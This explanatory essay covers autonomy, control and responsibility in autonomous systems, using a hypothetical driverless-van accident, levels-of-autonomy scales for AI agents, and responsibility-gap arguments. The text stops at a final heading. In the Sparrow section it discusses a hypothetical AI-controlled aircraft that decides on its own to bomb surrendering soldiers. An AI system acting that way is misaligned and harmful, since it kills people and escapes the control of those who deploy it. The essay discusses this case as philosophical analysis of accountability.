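# Responsibility and control in autonomous systems

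## What do autonomy, control and responsibility mean when a machine decides?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless vehicles, weapons that select targets, software that ranks job applicants, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions with tools as well as answering questions. People design, deploy and often monitor these systems, but when one does harm, it can be hard to say who had control of it and who should answer for the harm. Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy", "control" and "responsibility" each have several senses, and a sentence that is true in one sense can be false in another.

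A hypothetical accident helps distinguish the senses of autonomy, control and responsibility. A driverless van is delivering groceries in a town where a builder's skip blocks part of the road. A cyclist steers round the skip into the van's path. The van's software misclassifies her bicycle as part of the skip, and the van brakes too late, hits her and breaks her leg. The developer, which built the driving system, is in another country. The deployer is the supermarket chain that bought the vans and runs the delivery service. A supervisor employed by the chain watches ten vans on screens in an office across town and can stop any of them with a button.

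Each of them could have made the collision less likely. The developer could have tested the software on more bicycles in rain and poor light, or made the van slow down whenever it could not classify an object. The deployer could have kept its vans off that road, capped their speed, or given the supervisor three vans to watch instead of ten. The supervisor could have pressed the button if he had been looking at the right screen in the three seconds between the bicycle's appearance and the collision, but he was helping another van out of a blocked driveway. The cyclist could have waited behind the skip, though she could not have known that the approaching van had no driver.

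### Two senses of autonomy

People call the van autonomous, and they might also call the supervisor autonomous because he is an adult who makes up his own mind, but the word refers to a different property in each case.

The supervisor has personal autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own reasons. He can ask whether watching ten vans at once is a job anyone ought to do, decide that it is not, and resign. The philosopher Vincent Müller describes this ability to review one's present goals in light of higher-order goals and sometimes adopt different ones. In *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, Müller (2012) notes that the ability is central to one common explanation of free will.

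Müller defines technical autonomy as a relation between two agents, in which one is autonomous from the other to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. The van finds its way round town with little input from the supervisor, so it has a good deal of technical autonomy from him. The definition doesn't require reasons, reflection or a mind.

Philosophers are interested in personal autonomy partly because they treat it as a basis of responsibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Müller observes that responsibility implies autonomy in this strong sense, but autonomy does not imply responsibility. If the supervisor is responsible for the collision, he must be a self-governing person, but he could be self-governing without being responsible for this collision or any other. Inferring that the van is responsible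 because it is autonomous is weaker still, since that also swaps the technical sense of "autonomous" for the strong one. Müller concludes that a system can have degrees of technical autonomy without raising issues of responsibility. This is best read as a claim about whether the system itself bears responsibility, since a driverless van on a public road plainly raises such issues for the people who built it and run it.

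His point implies that a machine would need autonomy in the strong sense to be responsible, and no amount of driving unaided would give it that autonomy. It does not settle whether some future machine could be responsible.

### Control, and where the human stands

Müller adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that autonomy also concerns power, and asks "who is in control, and who is responsible?" Control over a system like the van is the power to set its limits beforehand, to steer it while it runs, or to stop it. Different people often hold these powers. The developer fixed how the software distinguishes bicycles from skips, months before the accident and for every van. The deployer chose the streets, the hours and the number of vans per supervisor. Neither of them could do anything about the bicycle that afternoon. The supervisor could, since he can send a van a new route or halt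 it, but he cannot change what the software recognises. The cyclist had no control over the van.

Engineers describe the supervisor's position in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. A human is "in the loop" when the cycle cannot finish without one, as when the van stops at the skip and waits for the supervisor to approve the manoeuvre. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the human watches and may intervene, as when the supervisor watches the van go round the skip. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody is in a position to intervene as the system runs, as would happen if the chain sent its vans out overnight with nobody supervising them.

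If a supervisor in the loop stops paying attention, the van stays at the kerb, whereas a van with a supervisor on the loop drives on. One van can also combine all three arrangements, needing approval for a change of route, driving under observation, and applying its emergency brake faster than anyone in an office could react. The man with the ten screens was on the loop for the driving that hurt the cyclist. That label describes his place in the process, but whether a person in that place can do much good is a separate factual question.

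### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of the senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He began with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reproduces in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the lives and property lost.

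Hart used the story to distinguish four senses of responsibility. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as captain. Causal responsibility means bringing something about, and storms can have it as well as people. Liability-responsibility means having to pay, make amends or undergo punishment. Capacity-responsibility is the ordinary ability to understand, reason and control one's conduct, which the doctors found that the captain had.

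Two of these can apply to the van as well as to people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and applies only the first to AI systems. *What's my role?* (2024) gives the example of an automated driving system, which has the task of driving for as long as it is switched on. A newspaper could therefore correctly write that the software was responsible for driving the van, without accusing it of wrongdoing.

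Causal responsibility is broader still. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. If the software's mistake, the van's speed, the supervisor's attention to another screen, the skip and the cyclist's swerve were together enough for the collision, but would not have been enough with any one of them missing, then each is a cause. That includes the cyclist's swerve, though nobody would infer that she is to blame for her own broken leg. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and they point out that some accident investigators avoid the word "cause" because people take it to imply blame.

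Answerability lies between causing harm and deserving blame for it. A person is answerable when others can properly call on them to explain and justify what they did. Hart's four senses do not include it under that name. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), published in *Philosophy Compass*, explains it clearly with the example of a neighbour who has driven into your parked car. You would not condemn him at once, but you would expect an explanation, and you could fairly criticise him for walking off with a shrug. He may say that he swerved to miss a child, which justifies what he did, or that his well-maintained steering suddenly failed, which excuses it. Either reply averts the blame, and in giving it he accepts that the damage was his to explain. If he has no good reply, he is blameworthy, meaning that he deserves blame for a wrong.

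Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that someone answers for their actions when no blame follows. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, criticises Hart for making responsibility revolve around sanctions and the like. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering justifications and excuses, good or bad. He argues that this ability would still matter morally if people abolished trials, punishment and reparation. On his view, the cyclist who asks the supervisor "why didn't you stop it?" wants something worth having, whether or not she wants him punished.

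More than one person may ask for an account. The philosopher Shannon Vallor's Edinburgh Declaration, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, presents responsibility as a relation and focuses on the people to whom someone is responsible. The supervisor owes his employer an account of how he divided his attention. The deployer owes the cyclist an account of why one man had to watch ten vans, which the supervisor cannot give on its behalf.

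Liability is a legal duty to pay or to be punished, and it does not always coincide with blame. If the supervisor was watching football on his phone, he is blameworthy, and the supermarket chain may have to compensate the cyclist for his negligence even if it trained him well and staffed the office generously. Lawyers call this duty to pay for an employee's wrong vicarious liability. If he watches football all afternoon and no van hits anyone, he still deserves blame for neglecting his post, but he owes no compensation because this kind of liability requires harm. The developer might be liable too, without being at fault. Under strict liability, as Johnson explains, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

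Criminal guilt often requires more than moral blame does. According to *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a defendant in England can be convicted of criminal damage only if he intended the damage or realised that his action would or might cause it. Someone who breaks something through mere carelessness deserves moral blame but is not guilty of that offence.

### The control condition and the knowledge condition

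On the usual view, a person who causes a harm deserves blame for it only if they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that they had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking.

Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this pair of conditions at the core of Hart's book and traces it back at least to Aristotle. On this view, people are answerable for their actions because they can grasp the considerations that bear on what they do and can direct their own behaviour. Porter and colleagues, who also place themselves in an Aristotelian tradition, apply the conditions to a particular event. They require that the person could practically have chosen not to cause it and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The difference matters because an adult with every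 capacity on Hart's list can still fail both conditions in a particular case.

*Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a broken vase to show how a person can lack control or knowledge. A guest walking down a hallway knocks over the host's valuable Ming vase. If a running child shoved the guest into it, the guest had no control over the fall. If someone had just set the vase down behind a door that the guest then opened, the guest controlled the door but did not know about the vase and could not have been expected to. The guest helped cause the breakage in both cases but is not to blame in either. Criminal law has long recognised such excuses. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, lists being unconscious, or mistaken about the physical consequences of one's movements, among the conditions that free a person from punishment for serious crimes.

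The same failures can occur in the supervisor's office. He lacked control if he pressed the button in time but a faulty connection delayed the signal, and he lacked knowledge if his screen had frozen on a picture of an empty street. The developer seems to meet the control condition more easily, since it had years to change the software. Most of the argument would be about whether it should have known that its classifier might fail on a bicycle beside a skip in the rain. The "should have known" standard keeps ignorance from excusing people who could have found out but did not try.

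Writers differ over when the conditions apply. Porter and colleagues make them conditions of moral authorship, which makes it reasonable to ask someone for their reasons. On that account, the supervisor with the frozen screen was not morally responsible for failing to stop the van, and it is not reasonable to demand that he justify himself. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* treats moral answerability as typically strict, so that a person must answer even for harm done through blameless accident or ignorance. The supervisor then has to reply, and "my screen had frozen" is a perfectly good reply. He escapes blame on both accounts, but the cyclist has a claim to an answer from him only on the second.

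It is also possible that nobody will meet the conditions. If the developer could not have foreseen the error, the deployer had good grounds to trust the vans, and the supervisor had no time to act, people may feel strongly that someone ought to be responsible even though nobody qualifies. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether machines like the van produce one.

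## Why is a machine autonomous only to a degree?

Whether the van leaves a responsibility gap seems to depend on how autonomous it is, since a machine that does everything without people seems to be one that no person controls. We can say how autonomous the van is only after specifying from whom it is autonomous and in doing what. Müller reaches this view by starting with the everyday idea of a machine that acts by itself and correcting it step by step.

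### From "by itself" to a relation between agents

In the everyday sense, an autonomous system responds to its environment by itself, without a script written beforehand. This fits the word's Greek roots, which mean giving oneself one's own law. But Müller points out that outside causes act on every system all the time, and it may be hard even to say where a system ends. The van stops at a red light because light reaches its camera, and it recognises kerbs because engineers trained its software on many pictures of them. If "by itself" means free of outside causes, nothing is autonomous, not even people. Anyone who allows some outside causes must therefore say which ones count against autonomy.

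Control engineers judge a system's autonomy by how little its user interferes, on a scale from full user control to none. Müller also counts interference from others. On his definition, X is autonomous from Y to the degree that X pursues its goals without Y's input. Y may give input on some things and not others, so it often helps to say in what respect a system is autonomous, such as in finding its way. A taxi driver, for example, takes the destination from the passenger but no advice on when to change gear, so it would be odd to ask for a single figure covering both.

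Y must also be an agent, something with goals of its own. Müller gives the example of a living being that can survive only in one particular cave. It depends on the cave completely, but he would not call it less autonomous for that. A microorganism that lives inside a larger organism does have less autonomy in relation to its host, and very young animals often have less than adults. The van's dependence on dry streets and a charged battery is like the creature's dependence on its cave. A flood can stop the van without making it less autonomous, because the flood has no goals and gives nobody control over the van. Requiring Y to be an agent connects autonomy to control, because whatever a machine is autonomous from must then be a person or other goal-pursuing system that might have directed it but did not.

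Müller advises against a definition that requires goals to belong only to living, self-producing systems, as one tradition in biology holds. A van can then have a goal simply in the sense that its makers built it to bring about some outcome.

### Setting one's own goals

Many people would say that a machine is autonomous only if it sets its own goals. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, attribute this view to Michael Luck and his co-authors, who were dissatisfied with relative definitions of autonomy. If they are right, a machine that does not set its own goals is not autonomous to any degree.

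Müller replies that goal-setting has causes like everything else. A machine sets its goals within limits fixed by its design. People are in a similar position, since they too review their goals in light of higher-order ones. Suppose the van's software decides to deliver to Mill Street before Church Lane. It sets itself that goal in order to keep lateness down, which the supermarket chain told it to do. If the chain let it choose between punctuality and low energy use, it would choose based on a further goal, perhaps keeping costs down. At each stage the van pursues a higher goal with less input from the chain, so Müller treats goal-setting as a further degree of autonomy from some other agent.

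The argument refutes the idea that a machine that sets its own goals no longer stands in relation to other agents, but it doesn't show that letting a machine set its goals is a small step. A chain that gives up control over punctuality and energy use loses a choice that shapes thousands of later ones, which is a far bigger concession than letting the van pick its lane.

Müller's definition, applied to the van, produces a grid:

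| The van's autonomy from | In steering | In choice of route | In choice of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the supervisor | High: he gives no input unless he halts it | Medium: it plans the route, but he can send another | High: he has no say in what it delivers |
| the deployer | High: the chain gives no input once it sets off | Medium: the chain decides which streets it may use | Low: the chain decides what goes to whom |
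| the developer | Fairly high: nobody wrote a script for this skip | High: the developer has no say over this town's streets | Mixed: the developer fixed aims such as avoiding collisions, but not the deliveries |

The van is highly autonomous from the supervisor in its choice of goal, even though it chooses no goals of any importance, because the chain gives all the input and the supervisor gives none. A machine can therefore be highly autonomous from one person while someone else tightly controls it.

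The entry for the developer and steering depends on what counts as input. The developer built the software that controls every turn of the wheel, and if building it counts as input to everything it later does, no machine is autonomous from its maker. Müller's contrast between scripted and flexible systems suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. The most scripted system is a lookup table, which lists a finite number of situations and an action for each, so its maker has supplied every response in advance. A system that pursues its goals successfully in situations its maker did not foresee is more autonomous from its maker, though the maker still chose its design. The van's software is much closer to the flexible extreme, and it hit the cyclist in a situation its developer had not foreseen.

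No single number sums up the grid, because any total needs weights, and the right weights depend on who is asking. If low autonomy scores 0 and high scores 2, a van that steers itself but makes the deliveries the chain orders scores 2 for steering and 0 for goals. A van that is steered by a remote driver, but whose software picks which customers to serve, scores 0 for steering and 2 for goals. Both total 2. However, an injured cyclist cares about who was steering, while a customer whom the van never visits cares about who picked the customers. Doubling the weight on steering ranks the first van as more autonomous, and doubling the weight on goals ranks the second higher. The ranking does not depend on the weights only when one machine gets no more input than the other from anyone in any respect, and less in at least one. The entries in the grid also change during a trip. If the van has to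 wait at the skip until the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, its autonomy from him in steering is low for that half-minute and high again afterwards.

### What each scale measures

Engineers have nonetheless rated autonomy on scales since the 1970s, and each scale covers part of such a grid. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles, in particular the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten-level scale divides a decision between one person and one computer. At level 1 the person decides unaided. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then a recommendation, but the person still decides. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to veto the choice. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person.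 At level 7 it always tells the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it judges the matter worth reporting. At level 10 it also decides whether to act at all.

A van that waits at the skip for the supervisor's approval before pulling out is at level 5 for that manoeuvre. If it will pull out in ten seconds unless he objects, it is at level 6. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz observe in *Autonomy Reconsidered* (2021) that these levels assume the machine's ability and specify the relationship, meaning who has the job of starting, ending or interrupting the machine's behaviour.

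In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single scale with four, for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They pointed out that designers can automate each of these to a different extent. If the van's supervisor had to approve every manoeuvre, he would control the selection of actions but the software would still do the analysis, a division that a single level would hide. His screen might show a request to approve going round a skip after the software had already merged the bicycle into the skip's outline.

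For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines levels 0 to 5 of driving automation in its standard J3016. At level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, but the car works only within set conditions, such as one town in fair weather. At level 5 it can drive wherever a person could. The lower levels differ in what the person must do, and the step from level 4 to level 5 widens the conditions without changing the person's role, but no level depends on who picks the destination.

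*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Its example varies only that role, keeping the same model, tools, computer, and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- The user as *operator* does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
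- The user as *collaborator* edits a plan that the agent drafts, splits the work with it, and can take over its part at any time.
- The user as *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- The user as *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires consent.
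- The user as *observer* can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency, and can do nothing else.

This scale measures the agent's autonomy from its user, which may be another program. Feng and colleagues count a chatbot that sends a medical question to a specialised agent as that agent's user. The scale leaves out the developer and the range of things the agent can do. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy but very little scope for action.

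Calling a system an "agent" doesn't place it on any of these scales. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently on someone's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat a system as more or less of an agent on five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

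### The quarrel over levels

The US Department of Defense has funded many studies of levels of autonomy. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed a large number of them. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), calls the studies counter-productive and tells the department to give up levels. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and a commander can delegate some while keeping a human in the loop for others. A drone might fly itself between two points while a person aims its camera. It is then at several levels at once, and the mixture changes during the mission. Levels also direct attention to the computer, although the mission depends on how well the computer and its operator work together. The task force thought that developers who treated higher levels as goals had built machines that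 performed single functions impressively but coped badly with surprises.

The task force recommended that designers list the cognitive functions a mission needs and decide openly which to assign to a person and which to a computer, instead of using levels of autonomy. These assignments may differ between phases of the mission, and between the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander.

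Bradshaw and colleagues endorse the recommendation and add objections of their own. The most damaging is that levels do not reliably form an order. They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. If one machine is high on the first and low on the second, and another is the reverse, it is unclear which ranks higher. Self-sufficiency, they add, also depends on the situation. A home thermostat works without help in a living room but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Several of their other objections are that levels give designers too little guidance and ignore teamwork. These are fair points about engineering, but a scale that is a poor guide for designing machines can still be usable for describing existing ones.

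The Defense Science Board concedes something similar in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote. It says that readers often misinterpret Sheridan's levels as describing whole vehicles and stages of increasing difficulty, and that the levels served as a tool for capturing what was going on in a system. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to giving a whole machine one level for a whole mission, and much less to giving a level to one function, in relation to one person, for a stated period.

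Rules can refer to a level on a scale more easily than to a full list of functions. The person in the driver's seat of a car needs to know whether he may read a newspaper, and the difference between SAE levels 2 and 3 largely settles that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the SAE scale as a case where both regulation and industry practice are based on levels. The framework sorts AI agents into three tiers of risk, each with its own recommended safeguards. It combines a level from Feng and colleagues' scale with scores on twelve other dimensions, including how many people a failure could affect and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

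This is a sensible way to use a scale, as one input among several, but the sharp cutoff has a drawback. Any agent whose user only observes goes straight into the highest tier, so the calculator that runs unsupervised all day would join an agent that moves money between banks. A regulator may accept such misclassifications in exchange for a rule that people can apply quickly.

### Ability and permission

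Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness also separates what a machine can do from what people let it do. Early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, which they call over-trust, is to let a machine operate freely in situations it can't handle.

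Goodrich and colleagues offer a way to put a number on the ability side. Take every course of events that a machine's program can bring about, from any starting state and within a time limit. They call this set its behaviour potential, BP. The courses of events that reach the goal make up its success potential, SP. The ratio between the sizes of the two sets is the machine's fulfilment:

Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

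A machine with a ratio of 1 always succeeds without help. A thermostat attached to a powerful enough air conditioner has a ratio of 1 if its goal is to bring the room down to a set temperature within twenty minutes. But its behaviour potential is tiny because it can only switch the air conditioner on and off, so it can seem both perfectly autonomous and hardly autonomous at all. The ratio also depends on conditions. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid and found that fulfilment was high when the robot moved in the intended direction nine times out of ten and low when it did so four times out of ten, although they also changed the time limit between the two cases.

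The ratio doesn't account for whether a machine needs permission to act. A rover might succeed from nearly every starting point and still have to wait for an engineer's consent before each move. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action.

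Most tests of AI agents measure capability. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, and TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 tasks of the kind a software company gives its employees. An agent's scores on these tests don't show how much freedom its deployer will grant it. Feng and colleagues propose a different test, in which an agent first attempts the tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. This test comes closer to measuring autonomy, but it still mainly measures how much help the agent needs. If an agent can finish alone but its deployer requires approvals, the result will depend on whether the testers leave the approvals switched on.

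The same caution applies to reports of how long a task an AI agent can complete, which researchers measure by the time a skilled person would need. Task length measures capability rather than autonomy. An agent that can finish a day's work may still have to ask before each payment, and its deployer can remove that requirement overnight without changing the model. Longer tasks make deployers more tempted to remove it, so capability and autonomy may well rise together in practice.

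### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Müller defines autonomy as independence from other agents, in particular from a system's maker and user, and thinks it follows that more autonomy implies less control. He accepts this loss of control because nobody can fully anticipate the real world, so a machine needs a great deal of autonomy to succeed there. His example is the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, when no existing robot could work inside a reactor unless people could specify beforehand what the inside was like. He also thinks that people will deal with autonomous machines much as they deal with one another, by working out what the other is trying to do, and that they will find this easier than technical control. He is less optimistic in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he links higher autonomy to higher risk and predicts that machines will become more autonomous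 anyway because productivity gains require it.

The implication does hold for steering, by definition: the more often the supervisor steers the van, the less it drives without his input. But control also includes the power to stop a machine or set its limits beforehand, and a person can hold a power without using it. On a day when the supervisor never touches his button, the van gets no more input from him than it would without the button, but the button still gives him more control over it. Even the observer on Feng and colleagues' scale keeps an emergency off-switch. Müller could answer that the definition should count input the van would have to accept as well as input it receives. The button would then reduce the van's autonomy and his claim would survive, but only because the definition now includes a lack of control.

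Limits set in advance are a bigger problem for the claim. The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as self-government within programmed boundaries, and notes that software contains the limits designers place on what they delegate to the computer. If the chain bars its vans from the streets around a school, each van still steers itself everywhere else, but the chain has already ruled out a van hitting a child at the school gate. To make such limits official, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

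One argument for Müller's view is that people who set limits have to guess what will happen, and he wants autonomy for the cases nobody can guess. The strength of this argument depends on the limit. A rule that the van must slow down for any object it cannot classify would not have helped the cyclist, because the software did classify her bicycle, as part of a skip. Feng and colleagues raise a similar problem for agents that must seek approval before consequential actions, since an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. Limits like these depend on the machine's own classifications and fail when those are wrong. A speed cap would have made the collision slower however the software classified the bicycle.

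More autonomy can even extend a person's control in another respect. The supervisor can direct the routes of ten vans only because he doesn't have to steer any of them, though he may not be able to watch all ten well enough to step in. The Defense Science Board emphasizes this benefit in its report, where it partly argues for using more autonomy. The Board complains that the word "autonomy" makes some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, and it assures them that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because "at some level" covers both somebody who set a limit months ago and somebody with a hand on the controls.

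Müller's claim is therefore true of steering by a particular person, but false if it means that control as a whole shrinks as autonomy grows, because control often passes to someone else. Suppose the chain dismissed its supervisor and capped the vans at walking pace. The vans would need less input from people while they drove, but the chain would have more power over how badly they could hurt anyone. Nobody would be left to see a cyclist and stop a van, so the decision that mattered most to her safety would be the speed cap, set by a manager who never saw the street.

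## Does a machine's autonomy leave no one responsible?

When a supermarket chain replaces its supervisor with a speed cap, control over the vans passes to the manager who set the cap, and it seems natural for responsibility to pass with it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what they do. He coined the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, which involve "learning automata", machines that change their own behaviour as they learn from experience.

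Ordinary machines are less puzzling. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, notes that people usually attribute what a machine does to its developer or its user. Most legal systems put the fault on the developer when the machine does not perform as specified. Matthias thought that this division breaks down once a machine learns. His argument runs roughly as follows:

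1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over a machine that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experiences that neither its developer nor its user chose.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

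In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) restate Matthias's dilemma. People must either stop using learning machines or accept that nobody is responsible for them.

Premise 1 combines the control condition and the knowledge condition, so most of what is new in the argument is in premise 2. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, shows what Matthias meant by learning. Sony programmed the dog's walk, and the dog then adapted it to the shape of its owner's house. If such a dog learned a route that took it under people's feet at the top of the stairs, Sony would not have programmed that route and the owner would not have chosen it.

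Premise 2 as stated doesn't fit many current systems. If the developer of the driverless van froze its software before delivery, the van learned nothing on the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that later writers have relied less on learning than on the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of AI systems. Premise 2 can be restated in those terms, but it is then easier to dispute, because a developer can test a system that no longer changes. Tests can't reveal every mistake the system will make, but they can show how often it makes mistakes and in what conditions.

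### Sparrow's weapon

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The software has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Killing soldiers who surrender is a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court could justly try for it.

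Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are at fault if they were careless. But if they warned the military that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its programmers can foresee its choices. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft is the next candidate. Officers do answer for ordinary weapons that miss, since they know that bombs go astray. But choosing a target is different from missing one, and the more the aircraft's choices come from its own reasoning, the less fair it seems to Sparrow to punish the officer for them. He rules out the machine because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment. He concludes that nobody is responsible, and that sending such a weapon to war is therefore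 wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to direct fully but are too immature to be held responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon describe the resulting gap as a mismatch in competence, where the machine is competent enough to excuse the people around it but not competent enough to take on responsibility in their place. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same comparison against Sparrow, arguing that an officer who gives a child a gun is responsible if the child kills civilians, because the officer knew that something terrible might follow and that he would be unable to control it.

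It is hard to deny that the officer is responsible, but recruiting a child soldier is already a serious wrong before the child fires a shot. Sending out a well-tested weapon is not obviously wrong in itself, unless one already accepts Sparrow's conclusion. The comparison therefore shows that a lack of control is not always an excuse, but it does not settle whether someone who had good reason to trust the machine is excused.

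Oimann distinguishes between easy and hard cases. In an easy case, an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, or an operator uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon is then a tool, and the person who misused it is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Sparrow's argument depends on hard cases, and until recently most experts thought that no existing weapon could select and attack people in a changing environment without human intervention. The Kargu-2 drone is a possible exception. Oimann cites a United Nations report that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator.

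### Blame without a target, and many hands

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that when an agent causes harm, people look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them. But a robot is not a fitting target for retribution, and often nobody at the company will be either. Danaher worries partly that people will punish somebody anyway. The supervisor with ten screens is an obvious candidate, since he was the only person who could have stopped the van that afternoon.

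Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes a different obstacle, which does not depend on autonomy. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Writers on organisations call this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, its makers had tested it badly and overstated its reliability, and its error messages confused the hospital staff.

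*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap, in which even a good investigation would find no one responsible. Its example of many hands is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights to warn the captain. Several people were responsible for the disaster, and the difficulty was working out how responsible each of them was.

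Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see less of a difference. They think that bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps in blame without any learning machine, and that AI adds new versions of an old problem. The two views are compatible. On the *Herald*, several people plainly neglected their duties. If twenty contributors had each taken reasonable care, and none could have foreseen the combination that caused the harm, the problem of many hands would have become a responsibility gap.

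### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias described only one of four kinds of gap, which differ in the kind of responsibility that is missing. He described the culpability gap, which occurs when nobody deserves blame for a wrong. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards agency and a traffic regulator may all have contributed to how the car behaved.

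A moral accountability gap occurs when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis cannot tell her patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap occurs when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. This may happen when a government bases its decisions on software from a private company, whose analysts are harder for the public to question than civil servants are. An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it, as when engineers or managers look only at a system's technical benefits.

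Only the first of these examples depends on a machine acting in ways that nobody could foresee. The doctor's problem comes from opacity, the government's partly from outsourcing, and the engineers' from their own attitude. A machine with very little autonomy could produce all three problems. The gaps also reinforce one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, so a culpability gap may later help produce an active responsibility gap.

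### A gap that can be calculated

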